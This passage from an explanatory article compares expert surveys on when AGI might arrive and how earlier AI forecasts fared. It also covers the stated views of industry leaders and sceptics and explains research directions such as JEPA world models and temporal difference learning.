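| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at most non-physical work, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if before 2100 |
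| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for | 22% say it exists already |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is close to AGI in the performance sense. It limits the cost of running a system but not the cost of training it, and it compares the system with how well people did their jobs in 2025. A system that needed millions of examples to learn each of those jobs could qualify, even if it did very badly at a job invented in 2040.

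AI Impacts' first definition also looks like a performance test, but "every task" and "more cheaply" make it harder to pass for a system that needs many examples to learn. If training costs count, people remain cheaper at any task done too rarely to recoup the cost of the training examples. To do every rare task cheaply, a system would need to learn from little data or apply what it had learned from other tasks.

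Definitions can't explain all the differences. AI Impacts' first target includes physical work and allows no exceptions, so it should be harder to reach than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but its forecast date is eight years earlier. The two surveys asked different people, and a majority of a panel might take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

One person's beliefs could therefore support either side. A researcher might expect AI to do nearly all office work by 2035 but still to need thousands of examples for each new skill. She might tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to yield AGI, because by AGI she means a system that learns like a person. She could also give the Forecasting Research Institute an early date for AGI, since its definition doesn't mention learning. A better survey would describe a specific result, such as a model learning an unfamiliar trade from 1,000 hours of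 practice, and ask how likely it is with and without a new training method.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The median expert didn't expect a model to reach eight hours until 2030. That forecast allowed more than three years for a further 2.6-fold increase, even though one model had just doubled the record.

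*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is constant over 15 years. The Riemann hypothesis was proved about a year later. A single event with a 6% chance doesn't refute the forecast, but it is another case of progress coming early.

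AI Impacts' respondents have also moved their forecasts earlier. The median date for AI being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. If respondents had been equally likely to overestimate and underestimate progress, some of these revisions would probably have been to later dates. However, most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, so it may reflect one large surprise more than a steady bias.

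In one comparison, people who expected advanced AI sooner made more accurate forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast from the previous year's survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. The same forecasters' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on one year of benchmarks is modest evidence for a date several years away.

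The forecasting record suggests that the typical expert has been too cautious about what AI would achieve. But none of these forecasts concerned how much experience a system would need to learn something new, so experts could have underestimated benchmark scores and still be right that current methods lack a human-like ability to learn.

### Named positions

AI company leaders often expect much faster progress than these panels do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view (Fortune, 2025). Fortune notes that such predictions also help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy.

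| Person | Position | Role or interest |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki | November 2026: falling loss keeps bringing new abilities | Chief scientist of OpenAI |
| Greg Brockman | September 2026: believes OpenAI has reached AGI | President of OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | By March 2025: AGI could come as early as 2026 | Head of Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | Early 2026: an architecture as important as the transformer remains to be found | Head of OpenAI |
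| Demis Hassabis | December 2025: scaling might be enough, but one or two more breakthroughs are probably needed | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025: scaling will keep helping, but something important will be missing | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Yann LeCun | February 2025: scaling up language models alone won't reach human-level AI | Later founded AMI Labs |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026: the claim that AGI has arrived lacks evidence and definitions | Long-standing public critic of deep learning |

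The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Altman's remark doesn't commit him to the sceptics' view, because a better design could exist without being necessary for AGI.

Sceptics have financial interests too, since LeCun and Sutskever both run companies whose appeal to investors depends partly on the leading companies having missed something. That can't fully explain LeCun's view, because he already held it while working for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. Amodei has also said things that are hard to explain as salesmanship. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development and independent evaluators, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. Investment is some evidence of what people believe, since they lose money if they are wrong. But a company can profit from AI that is practically close to AGI without ever reaching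 AGI in the learning sense.

Sutskever is the clearest case of someone changing his mind. His work in 2012 helped show how powerful scaling was, but he now says the "age of scaling" ended in 2025 and the field is back in an "age of research", as Transformer reports. Dwarkesh Patel has also become less optimistic about scaling since his 2023 forecast. LeCun and Marcus have been sceptical for years, so their latest statements add less information.

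These positions are closer than the usual division into two camps suggests. LeCun's claim is about scaling language models alone, and Sutskever expects further gains from scale. Pachocki thinks AI systems might soon produce fundamental advances in pretraining, so he isn't assuming that current methods will stay the same. He and Sutskever could both expect new ideas to matter and disagree mainly about whether those ideas would improve pretraining or introduce a different way of learning.

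Pachocki's opinion deserves more weight than most on one question because he has seen OpenAI's unpublished training results. However, Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### What the sceptics are building

LeCun wants to build the world model that he thinks language models lack. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to model even how every leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description that can omit such details.

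One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part of a scene, x, into a list of numbers. A second network, P, uses that list to predict the numbers the encoder would give for the hidden part, y. Training reduces the difference between the two:

loss = |P(E(x)) − E(y)|²

The encoder could produce the same numbers for every scene. This would reduce the loss to zero without the system learning anything, so developers have to add a safeguard.

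Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, is an early test of the idea. Meta says it trained the system on over a million hours of internet video, then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. The robot's software chooses a movement by predicting the results of several options and picking the one that should bring it closest to the goal. Transformer reports that the robot could move objects it had never seen before. That is impressive for so little robot data, but a million hours of video is nearly ten times what a person sees while awake by age 18. Language models can also pick up simple tasks quickly after enormous pretraining, so the result doesn't yet show that JEPA learns more efficiently overall.

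Other researchers want systems to learn by trial and error without human text. A common method, temporal difference learning, updates a prediction as soon as a better one is available. Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 30 minutes, then meets traffic and revises the total to 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, she would raise her estimate for the next trip to 30 + 0.1 × (40 − 30) = 31 minutes, without waiting to see when she arrives. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described the method mathematically in the 1980s, and researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to work much the same way.

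The best-known success of learning without human examples is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself. It needed millions of games, far more than a person could play in a lifetime, and it had exact rules and a clear winner to learn from. A world model might reduce the practice needed by letting a system try actions in its own predictions first. According to Transformer, this so far works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Google DeepMind, like the sceptics' companies, is building large world models and trying to find out whether it can work for longer ones.
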